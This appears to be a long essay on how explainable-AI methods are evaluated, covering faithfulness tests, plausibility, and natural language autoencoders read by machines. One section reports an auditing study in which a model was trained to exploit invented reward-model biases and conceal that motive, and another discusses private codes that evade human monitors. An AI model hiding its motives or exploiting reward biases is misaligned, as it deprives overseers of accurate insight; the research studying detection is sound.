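A third way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a model that is already transparent. The lender's formula has no term for employment history, so any method that gives employment history a large score has failed. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes experiments of this kind by Riccardo Guidotti. Methods that explain a model with rules failed to recover all the features in the true rules as the number of features grew. Methods that score features missed some relevant ones and gave others the wrong weight.

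Results with planted cues in images are also mixed. In one experiment on chest X-rays, only two of six XAI methods were highly sensitive to a planted misleading signal. Human raters could not have produced these results, because they would have had to know about the signal.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

That X-ray result comes from a review of the evidence by Jin and colleagues (2023), *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*. They go further than Jacovi and Goldberg, arguing that developers should not aim for plausibility even when their methods are already reasonably faithful. Of 181 papers from 2014–2020 that introduced an XAI method and evaluated it quantitatively, 68 used plausibility as a criterion, making it the most common one.

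Jin and colleagues argue mainly that every model makes mistakes, and a method that makes all explanations more convincing also makes the explanations of mistakes more convincing. They call a plausible explanation of a wrong output misleading. They applied 16 XAI methods to brain tumour classifiers and measured plausibility by how much of each heatmap's highlighting fell inside the tumour that experts had outlined. The methods with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations. This result follows partly from the definition of misleading, and their argument rests on that connection.

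Jin and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with the help of an AI system and its heatmaps. The surgeons rated how closely each heatmap matched their clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the AI and 3.82 for the 95 that did not. They still found an effect of plausibility after controlling for how easy each scan was. But a surgeon who had independently reached the AI's answer would probably also find its heatmap sensible, so the data can't show how many surgeons the heatmaps persuaded.

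A theorem in the same paper shows the drawback of this. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and an AI 90%, and the doctor accepts the AI's answer in a random 70% of cases. Together they are right 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87% of the time, less than the AI alone. More plausible explanations might persuade the doctor to accept every answer, but that would only raise the figure to 90%, the AI's own accuracy. For the two together to do better than either alone, the doctor must accept the AI's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong, so explanations would have to look less plausible when the AI is wrong.

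Jin and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding the correlation between plausibility and correctness, rather than plausibility itself. The system that highlights punctuation would score very well on this measure, so they treat faithfulness as a separate minimum requirement.

### Testing the method apart from the display

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, propose evaluating two parts of an XAI system separately: the algorithm that extracts information from the model and the interface that presents it. They would validate the algorithm mostly by computation and the presentation with users. Software engineers work in a similar way, testing components separately before they test the whole program and finally check whether it meets users' needs.

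If the lender's loan officers made worse decisions with a new explanation tool, a study of the whole tool would not show whether the attributions were wrong or the officers had misread a bar chart. Under Sokol and Vogt's proposal, an analyst would first check that the tool computes −4 and −12, and the officers would then try several ways of displaying these numbers. Sokol and Vogt favour this order because they think an effective but incorrect explanation can do harm, whereas a correct but ineffective one wastes effort.

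They ask for too little testing in two cases. They suggest that a new algorithm for counterfactuals needs only technical validation, because researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly with people. Yet they warn that results from user studies often don't transfer to new settings, and the credit refusal that required "checking_account" to exceed 0.50 shows that a familiar format can still leave out what a reader needs. They also treat the explanations of inherently interpretable models as guaranteed to be faithful, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg tell researchers to test.

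### Unnatural inputs

The removal test has a serious technical weakness, because a black patch is itself new information, and a detector that has never seen a street with a black square in it may react to the square. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion missingness bias. When they blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, a standard image classifier classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on the pattern of black squares.

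This can ruin the test. Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked parts of pictures according to four sets of LIME explanations: the classifier's own, those from the same type of network with a different random start, those from a different type of network, and random ones. Removing the parts changed the classifier's predictions at about the same rate for all four sets, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one. In our example, the score may have fallen from 0.96 to 0.40 because the detector relies on the stripes, or because a large black rectangle on the road disrupts its output.

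Researchers have tried several remedies. A vision transformer processes a picture as a set of patches, so researchers can drop patches instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues did this, the model's own explanations clearly beat the random ones. Other networks can be retrained on pictures with missing parts, but this produces a different model, which may rely on different features. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network unchanged and fit a simple correction to its outputs, so that its predictions for masked inputs better match those for the originals. In one of their examples, masking irrelevant parts of a brain scan had changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible.

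Their correction takes little compute, and LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected model scored better on a test of whether the top-ranked features are enough to preserve the prediction. But the correction learns to preserve predictions when features are missing, so some of this improvement may not come from better explanations.

Choosing what to replace a removed feature with is a problem even without a neural network. The colleague from the previous section earns 50 and has three late payments. If we remove a feature by setting it to zero, income matters most, because removing it lowers the score by 20 points, while removing the late payments raises it by 18. If we keep the same formula but use the average applicant's values instead of zero, income makes no difference and the late payments make a difference of 12 points.

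In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a linear model, one group of XAI methods is optimal on the removal test if zeros replace the removed pixels, and a different group is optimal if random noise alters them. They also compared more than 15 methods on a standard image classifier, and the ranking changed with the replacement. The existing replacements that removed information well also tended to produce unnatural pictures. The researchers designed a new replacement that improves this trade-off, but readers can still learn very little from a single removal score if they don't know which replacement was used.

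### Measures that disagree

Different tests can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders, because a feature the detector needs may not be enough on its own. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence after removing the top-ranked features, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after removing everything else, and lower is better. In our example, removing the stripes lowers confidence by 0.56 and removing the body lowers it by 0.16, so heatmap A has the better comprehensiveness. But suppose the body alone gives a confidence of 0.35 and the stripes alone give 0.20. Keeping only the body then lowers confidence by 0.61 and keeping only the stripes lowers it by 0.76, so heatmap B has the better sufficiency.

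Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity. Infidelity treats each attribution as a prediction of how fast the output changes with that feature, and averages the squared errors. If we apply it directly to the lender, the weights 0.4 and −6 have an infidelity of 0. SHAP's −4 and −12 do badly because lowering income by 1 reduces the score by 0.4, whereas the attribution of −4 predicts a rise of 4. Both pairs are accurate, but SHAP's values are differences from the average applicant rather than rates of change.

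The disagreement is also common in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites experiments in which popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly, and the method that scored best on one measure often scored worst on another. It recommends reporting several measures and where they disagree. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups, 18 of which directly address faithfulness, and found that few have a threshold for a good score. They suggest at least comparing explanations with random ones.

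Disagreement between tests of faithfulness undermines any claim that a method is faithful if the claim doesn't name the test used. It doesn't justify relying on human ratings instead, because people's preference for an explanation doesn't show that it is accurate.

The shortage of known right answers is harder to overcome. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that in most cases there are no true attributions to compare with, so scores give only a rough comparison of methods. Planted cues help rule out methods, since one that misses an obvious cue deserves little trust elsewhere. But a method that finds the cue may still fail on a model that combines thousands of subtle ones.

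Jacovi and Goldberg anticipated some of these difficulties. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must be wrong somewhere, and they think a perfectly faithful one will probably never exist. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. For instance, LIME's explanation of the lender that ignores income above 44 is faithful only near the applicant's income.

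### What people still have to decide

People choose the features, the replacement values and the test, so the process always involves human judgement. Shanklin and colleagues argue that these choices depend on what an explanation claims, and that the setting can justify some of them. Their example is the notice in which American lenders must give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision.

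Suppose our applicant's notice gives late payments as the only reason for the refusal. The applicant would have got the loan with an average number of late payments, like the neighbour, or with an average income and the same three late payments, like the colleague. The notice is therefore faithful if a principal reason is one without which the applicant would have got the loan, but not if it is one that would have been enough for a refusal by itself.

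The formula can't determine which meaning is right. Lawyers might look to the wording and purpose of the regulations, and researchers could ask applicants how they understand the notice. Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons and found that the legal setting supported some of its choices but not others. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Jacovi and Goldberg themselves later called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and proposed that explanations be faithful to the causal story that people take them to tell.

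This gives readers a larger role than the 2020 guidelines did, but it does not let them judge whether an explanation is accurate. Applicants can show that they take "late payments" to mean "you would have got the loan without them". Whether that is true depends on the formula, not on how many applicants find it convincing.

### How far the two views conflict

The view that explanations need a human reader and the view that people should not judge accuracy conflict only over whether researchers must assess every aspect of an explanation with people. Jacovi and Goldberg are right to reject this requirement for faithfulness. A removal test may be flawed, but its flaws concern the model and the inputs, and researchers can investigate and reduce them. Adding more raters doesn't reduce their ignorance of what the model computed.

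There is hardly any conflict over whether people should assess usefulness. Jacovi and Goldberg endorse user performance as a measure of it, Jin and colleagues call experiments with people the gold standard, and Dembinsky and colleagues, who review only automatic measures, say that these cannot replace human assessment of whether an explanation helps. The guidelines also do not exclude people from every experiment on faithfulness. In forward simulation, researchers score volunteers on whether they predicted the model's output, not on whether they liked the explanation. The volunteers' skill and background knowledge still affect the result, so there is reason to be cautious about using it to measure faithfulness.

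A lender that has tested its attributions against the model could skip testing them with loan officers only if accuracy scores reliably predicted how much the officers would benefit. Finding out whether they do requires experiments, because the definition of accuracy can't settle it.

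## The view that machines can also receive and use explanations

The lender could give its attributions to a program instead of a loan officer. Before each refusal is sent, the program might check whether late payments account for more than half of the applicant's shortfall and, if so, order a fresh copy of the credit record. For our applicant, late payments account for 12 of the 16 points, so the program would order one. If one of the three late payments belongs to someone else with a similar name, the lender may find this out without anyone looking at the attributions.

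Someone who believes that only people can interpret explanation outputs could answer that the programmer interpreted them in advance by writing the rule. But an engineer also wrote the rule that makes the self-driving car brake when the detector's confidence exceeds 0.9, and hardly anyone would conclude that pedestrian detectors work only within a human-computer interaction. Machines also sometimes use explanation outputs when nobody has written a rule for each response.

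### Definitions that leave the recipient open

Some researchers define XAI to include explanations for machines. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) describe the field as making AI systems intelligible to their users, "be they humans or machines". They care more about what the recipient will do with an explanation than about who or what the recipient is.

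Their example is a mobile network of the near future, where video must reach users within 25 milliseconds. One AI agent predicts that delays will soon exceed this limit. Attributions show which measurements contributed most to the prediction, and rules written by experts link these measurements to a likely cause, such as a congested router port. Another agent then looks for a different route through the network. If there isn't one, the explanation is a set of constraints that cannot all hold at once, with a suggestion about which to relax. People may also want to see these explanations, but the network could act on much of what they contain before anyone read them. *XABPs* (2025), which covers autonomous business processes, also lists connected systems and AI agents as recipients of explanations, alongside managers and end users.

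If machines can be recipients, researchers need a way to tell whether an explanation has helped one. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers on the field's open problems and found a proposal to measure the usefulness of agent A's explanation by how much it improves agent B's performance on a task. Suppose a program finds 60 of 100 wrongful refusals without the lender's attributions and 75 with them. The attributions have then helped it find 15 more. The result would depend on how much information A may send and on what the agents already know, so researchers would have to fix both in advance.

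These definitions don't show that machines actually use explanations. Evidence for that has to come from working systems. Čyras and colleagues describe a scenario, and Saeed and Omlin list machine-to-machine explanation as a direction for future research.

### Explanations inside training

Saeed and Omlin expected explanations to become part of larger procedures for improving models. A simple way to do this is to penalise a model during training for relying on the wrong features. Training a pedestrian detector normally means adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on labelled photographs. Engineers can instead minimise

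prediction error + λ × share of attribution outside the pedestrian's box

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose training could end with either of two detectors.

| | Detector that relies on the stripes | Detector that relies on the body |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Share of attribution outside the box | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Total if λ = 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Total if λ = 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

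Training would otherwise favour the detector that relies on the stripes, because most pedestrians in the photographs are on zebra crossings, but the penalty makes it favour the other detector. The training program computes an attribution for every photograph it processes, perhaps millions of times, and uses each one to adjust the weights slightly. People had to draw the boxes, but they would have drawn them anyway to train the detector.

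Overlap with people's outlines is a sensible target here because the engineers are trying to change what the model uses, though it is a bad test of faithfulness. The attributions still have to be faithful. Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test, so a penalty based on its heatmaps might fall without making the detector rely any less on the stripes. Engineers can paint out the stripes to check whether the detector still finds the pedestrian.

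Explanations can also serve as training examples for another model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on the results of existing explanation methods. In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to the end of multiple-choice questions and recorded whether a model's answer changed when they removed the hint. They then trained explainer models to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.

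When the target model was Qwen3-8B, an explainer that began as a copy of it got the whole prediction right 83.4% of the time. An explainer built from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, was right 58.1% of the time, and Qwen3-8B without this training was right 8.9% of the time. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers changed.

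In another task, the explainers learned from existing descriptions of features, which are patterns in a model's activations that respond to something like city names. Trained on about 1,000 examples per layer, 0.8% of the full set, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores at describing its own features. By one measure, its descriptions ended up slightly better than the ones it had learned from, which contained errors. Li and colleagues still want people to check such explanations against experiments on the model wherever the stakes are high.

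They also suggest the reverse, which is training a model to behave as its explanations describe. If a model's explanation is that it ignored a hint, but removing the hint changes its answer, developers could train it to ignore hints so that the false explanation becomes true.

Karvonen and colleagues found a limit to learning from explanations. In their system, which discovered Gemma's mistake about randomNum, an AI agent notices odd behaviour, runs 5 to 15 experiments that edit the prompt, and writes an explanation. Each investigation costs roughly $1 to $2. Models trained on the experimental results got better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, even for prompts from a new source, but training on the written explanations gave mixed results. The researchers suspect that many of these explanations are partly wrong, whereas the experiments have measured outcomes.

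### Texts written for a machine to decode

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn a model's activations into short texts, have machine recipients both in training and in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the model that writes the text the verbalizer and the model that rebuilds the activation from it the reconstructor. If h is the activation, z the text and AR(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

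‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original list of numbers and the rebuilt one. The reconstruction score, which was 0.6 to 0.8 for the Claude models, is the fraction of variance explained, or 1 − (this average error ÷ the average error from always guessing the mean activation). If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

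Both parts start as copies of the model under study. The reconstructor learns by regression to bring its output closer to h. The verbalizer uses reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that allow a better reconstruction. Plain copies didn't work because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of a passage. This brought the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. In later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's wording close to the style it had learned.

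The reconstructor reads every text during this training, and people don't need to read any. The objective also doesn't require the text to make sense to people. In early runs without the summaries, some texts degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the finished NLAs relied on a private code by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction score dropped only a little, which suggests that the texts' ordinary meaning carried most of the information.

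Private codes do appear elsewhere. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small NLAs on stories and market scenes built from templates, so that the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the two parts of the NLA settled on some false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor gained little from this wording. An explanation passed between two machines can therefore be useful even if it is false and uninformative to people.

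### Useful texts with false claims

The texts are fluent but contain many false details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They used a language model to split each text into claims and compare them with the passage the target model was reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the passage. For example, one passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's text gave it as Kristopher Ellis.

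This measure may be too strict, because a claim about what the model predicts next could be true of the activation even if nothing in the passage supports it. That is hard to argue in the case of Kristopher Ellis, however.

The same texts were still informative. A language model that saw only the text picked the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time for each of the four NLAs. Even a text that invents a singer's name is a good clue that the passage is about a singer's name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own NLAs, whose claims about themes were more often right than their claims about names or quotations.

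More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They propose rewarding texts for narrowing down the range of possible activations rather than pointing to a single one, and this slowed the increase. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by changing the training recipe, but they also found that further training improves some of an NLA's capabilities while others level off or decline.

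One reason is that the verbalizer is often not penalized for a false detail. Dingeto changed single claims in the texts of a released NLA and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the test misses many real dependencies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. They recommend reading for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs in the texts for neighbouring words. An AI agent can follow this advice as well as a person can, and it counts repetitions faster.

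### Agents that use the texts to investigate a model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an AI agent with an NLA could find out why a model misbehaved. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. The supposed biases included scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advised seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

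The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, search the target's training data, use an NLA, or use a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that splits activations into labelled features. It succeeded only if its final report established that the target knew about reward model biases as a documented phenomenon; finding individual quirks was not enough. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, applied the NLA to the answer and found texts that mentioned known reward model biases.

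Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that, without access to the training data, agents won between 12% and 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. The texts therefore affected the outcome without a person having to interpret them.

The size of the difference is less certain than its existence, for several reasons:

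- The NLA started as a copy of the target, so it had already absorbed the invented documents, although its own training data did not include them.
- Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that the researchers had extended to give credit for evidence from a model's internals. They thought the earlier rubric was unfair to such evidence, and they tuned the new one on 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand. But the change could only help agents that had tools for reading internals.
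- The layer mattered. NLAs trained at a later layer of the target mentioned particular biases but not reward models.
- The benefit depended on what else the agents had. Those that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, did well without an NLA and gained nothing from having one. Those that could search all of the training data did win more often with an NLA.

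The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of quirks the agents found. It mostly helped them connect a quirk they had already seen to its cause.

Karvonen and colleagues got a less encouraging result on behaviour that nobody had planted. They gave an agent a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the model's behaviour. Agents that could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder did no better than agents with the transcript alone. This held for two target models and for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The NLA's texts usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they included a statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour.

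The tools' outputs changed the agents' answers, sometimes improving them and sometimes misleading the agents. The texts helped the agents name a hidden motive but not predict the effect of an edit, so usefulness seems to depend on the task for machines much as it does for people. An agent misled by a false description has still received and used it, so this too counts against the claim that explanation outputs have no effect until a person acts on them.

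### Identifying a state without describing it

A bank clerk might give a customer the correct reference number of a refused application and then add the false story about the change of jobs. Anyone could use the number to find the right file, but that wouldn't be evidence that the story was true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a similar objection to NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

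Suppose a verbalizer writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words identify the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. If the verbalizer had instead described what the state does by saying that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld conclude that a good reconstruction shows that a text has enough information to pick out an activation, but not that it describes the activation accurately.

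An experiment on one of the released NLAs supports them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to judge which of several texts best fitted an activation. The reconstructor chose the NLA's own text over texts for other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives differed from the NLA's text in a single false claim, it chose the NLA's text only 60.2% of the time, where chance would be 50%. This second test had a small sample (n = 35) and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The false claims were about the conversation, so anyone with the transcript could check them. Claims about what the model intends are probably no easier for the reconstructor to judge.

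The best evidence on the other side comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the texts. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's text suggested that the model was planning to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention succeeded only about half the time.

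In the other experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed the NLA's text so that even numbers earned a penalty, made the same kind of adjustment to the activation, and got more odd numbers than they did with a random adjustment. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edited text there already contained the answer, "mouse", whereas the change from reward to penalty doesn't mention odd numbers. But the result is fragile, because the model's behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the experiment doesn't appear to work through Anthropic's public interface.

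Šekrst and Geld accept these results but interpret them more cautiously. In their view, the edited word points the reconstructor to a different region of the activations, and the model may respond as it would to a prompt that threatened a penalty for even numbers. The state is causally connected to the choice, but it could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give a certain answer. They add that the evidence came from the model's behaviour after the change, not from the reconstruction score.

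I think they are right about the score and mostly right about the experiments. A strong push towards "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" even if it had never planned "rabbit". The edits show that the reconstructor can turn words into activations that the model acts on in roughly the expected way. They are weaker evidence that the original text was true, and a success with "rabbit" is little evidence that a text about another state is accurate.

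This matters most for hidden motives. In the auditing test, the researchers knew the answer because they had planted it, but developers who suspect a deployed model of deceiving them have no known answer to check against. Šekrst and Geld therefore want NLAs to report identifying and characterising claims separately, and to mark characterising claims as hypotheses until they pass an independent test. For example, a program could edit a characterising claim and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the program can make the corresponding change to the model's activation and test whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

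The objection is about whether the texts are true, which matters whether a person or a machine reads them. A text that identified a state but gave a false account of what it does would mislead an engineer as much as an agent. The proposed remedy also gives the texts another machine reader, since the program has to use each claim to decide what to test.

### The person at the end of the chain

Defenders of the human-reader view can reply that people are still involved, but at different stages. Researchers chose the model to investigate, wrote the agent's instructions and defined success, and in a real audit somebody would read the final report and decide whether to release the model. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), which follows Miller, treats explanation as a social process in which the recipient ultimately decides whether an explanation is good enough.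 On this view, the agent is a sophisticated instrument, and its report becomes an explanation only when a person understands it.

This is partly true, since agents investigate models for people, and a report that no one at the company could follow would be a poor basis for deciding on a release. People also did much of the work in the real audits. For example, researchers read the NLA's texts themselves to find out why Claude Opus 4.6 had answered in Russian.

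But the reply makes the original claim much weaker. In the auditing test, another model graded the reports, and the researchers hand-graded only the 22 they used to tune the rubric. If setting the task and reading the overall win rate are enough to make this a human-computer interaction, then a pedestrian detector also works only within such an interaction, because people choose the car's destination and read the accident statistics. The claim would then be true of nearly all software, not XAI in particular.

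If the person is at the end of the chain, researchers should also change what they test with people. An NLA writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 500,000 tokens, as much text as several novels. An agent may search all this text and give its supervisor one page. Asking volunteers to rate the full text would test the wrong recipient. It would be better to run the agent with and without the text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, and to test separately whether supervisors can tell a sound report from one based on a false description. The second test needs people, and the first can't replace it, because a supervisor who sees only the page may never learn that the agent relied on a claim like the one about Kristopher Ellis.

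On this reply, therefore, the evaluative reading of "only" still holds: the quality of an explanation depends on the person and the task, as long as "person" can mean whichever recipient uses the explanation at that point in the chain. The practical reading, that explanations have no effect until a person acts on them, no longer holds, because before anyone opens the report, the agent has already used the texts to choose its next questions and discard hypotheses, and in the detector's case, training has already changed the weights.

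The reply neither supports nor weakens the conceptual reading, on which something is an explanation only if someone can understand it. On that reading, the NLA's texts could count as explanations even if only an agent ever read them, because they are in English. Dingeto's private codes would not count, although the reconstructor uses them successfully.

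## Do automatic measures predict which explanations help people?

If faithfulness scores predicted how much each XAI method helps people, most user studies would be unnecessary. The lender could find out which attributions help its loan officers catch bad decisions by running a removal test that takes minutes, instead of a study that takes up weeks of the officers' time.

Many researchers work as if automatic measures predict which explanations help people. Stefanowski cites a review in which 97% of the papers noted that explanations serve users, but most included no user study.

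### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured how well heatmaps teach people to predict an image classifier, then compared the results with faithfulness scores. They recruited 1,150 people online and, after excluding those who failed practice questions or attention checks, analysed about 240 for each of three tasks:

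- **Huskies and wolves.** As in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The heatmaps were supposed to reveal this bias.
- **Leaves.** The classifier distinguished two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes. Participants had to discover a strategy that most non-experts don't know, probably involving the veins or the edges of the leaf.
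- **Foxes.** A standard classifier often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and participants had to work out when it would go wrong.

In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong half the time, so a participant who simply named the animal would predict only half of the classifier's answers.

Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures, and did this three times. There were eight groups of about 30 people. While studying, six groups each saw heatmaps from one XAI method, and a baseline group saw no heatmaps. A control group saw heatmaps of what tends to catch the eye in a picture, which a program can compute without the classifier. Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests, because a heatmap that revealed the classifier's answer would let people score well without understanding the classifier.

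Colin and colleagues define the usefulness of a method after K training examples as

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) ÷ P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the classifier's output for a new picture x, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of someone who studied K examples with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the prediction of someone who studied the same examples without them. If people predict the classifier correctly 60% of the time without explanations and 75% of the time with them, Utility-K is 0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 1.25. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The overall Utility score combines the results after 5, 10 and 15 examples.

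| Training heatmaps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

These scores are better for comparing methods within a task than between tasks. People without heatmaps already predicted about 75% of the answers in the leaf task, so even perfect predictions would have scored only 1.33. The highest possible score in the husky task was 1.62.

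Three methods significantly helped people with the huskies: GradCAM, occlusion (which covers one patch at a time and records the change in the output) and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the picture). Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so with the leaves, and nothing helped with the foxes. The control heatmaps didn't help in any task, so the gains did not come merely from having something extra to look at. Plain gradients tied for last on huskies and for first on leaves. Colin and colleagues suspect that the speckled heatmaps plain gradients produce suit fine details such as veins but obscure a large patch of snow.

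Faithfulness scores did not predict how useful the methods were to people. Colin and colleagues used a removal test and two other automatic measures, and found at best a weak relation, and possibly a negative one. The removal test rated the least useful methods in the husky and leaf tasks among the most faithful.

The evidence for a negative relation is weak. Six methods and three tasks give only 18 data points, six of which come from a task where none of the methods helped, and the leaf scores all lie between 1.05 and 1.13. The husky result is harder to dismiss, because usefulness varied a lot there and a lender who relied on the removal score would have chosen badly.

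### Faces, dogs and lighthouses

Other researchers have compared people and automatic measures on different tasks, and their results need careful reading because "usefulness" means something different in each.

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, showed 62 people partly masked photographs of happy and angry faces. Each photograph went from 5% visible to 60% in ten steps, starting with the pixels that one of three XAI methods had ranked most important to a neural network. People recognised the emotion soonest with guided backpropagation and latest with plain gradients. When the network classified the same masked photographs, no method was consistently best, and plain gradients sometimes did best.

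Biessmann and Refiano conclude that researchers should not rely on automatic measures alone. But their participants were judging facial expressions, not predicting the network's output. Guided backpropagation, which failed the randomisation test, tends to pick out edges, and a few edges around the mouth may be enough for a person to see a smile. The participants' consistent ranking is therefore poor evidence about which method would help people understand the network.

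Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, used a task closer to real use, asking 320 lay people whether a classifier had labelled a picture correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training pictures with that label. On pictures of everyday subjects, many of them difficult, people were right 72.4% of the time with confidence scores alone, 72.6% with GradCAM heatmaps, and 76.1% with similar pictures. Heatmaps from a program that finds the main object without consulting the classifier did about as well as GradCAM, at 72.1%. With dog breeds, none of the explanations improved on the 61.7% that people scored with confidence scores alone. Eleven machine learning experts also did better with similar pictures (76.7%) than with GradCAM (68.0%), though groups of five and six are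 too small to support firm conclusions.

The correlations between three automatic scores and people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. All three scores measured plausibility, by how well a heatmap matched a box that people had drawn around the object, so the result isn't evidence against faithfulness measures, though many readers take it that way. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated the correlations only for pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, where the right answer was always to accept the label. The result therefore can't show whether any score predicts how well people catch mistakes, which is what the lender wants its officers to do.

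*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023) reports the most favourable result for automatic measures. People and a neural network classified 60 photographs, each with all but 5% hidden. The visible parts were either chosen by two XAI methods, GradCAM and XRAI, to explain the network, or taken from where people had looked or outlines they had drawn. In the second of two experiments, 24 people judged whether a label such as "lighthouse" fitted, when the alternative was always a similar scene, such as a windmill. The network was counted as correct if the right label was among its top five out of 365.

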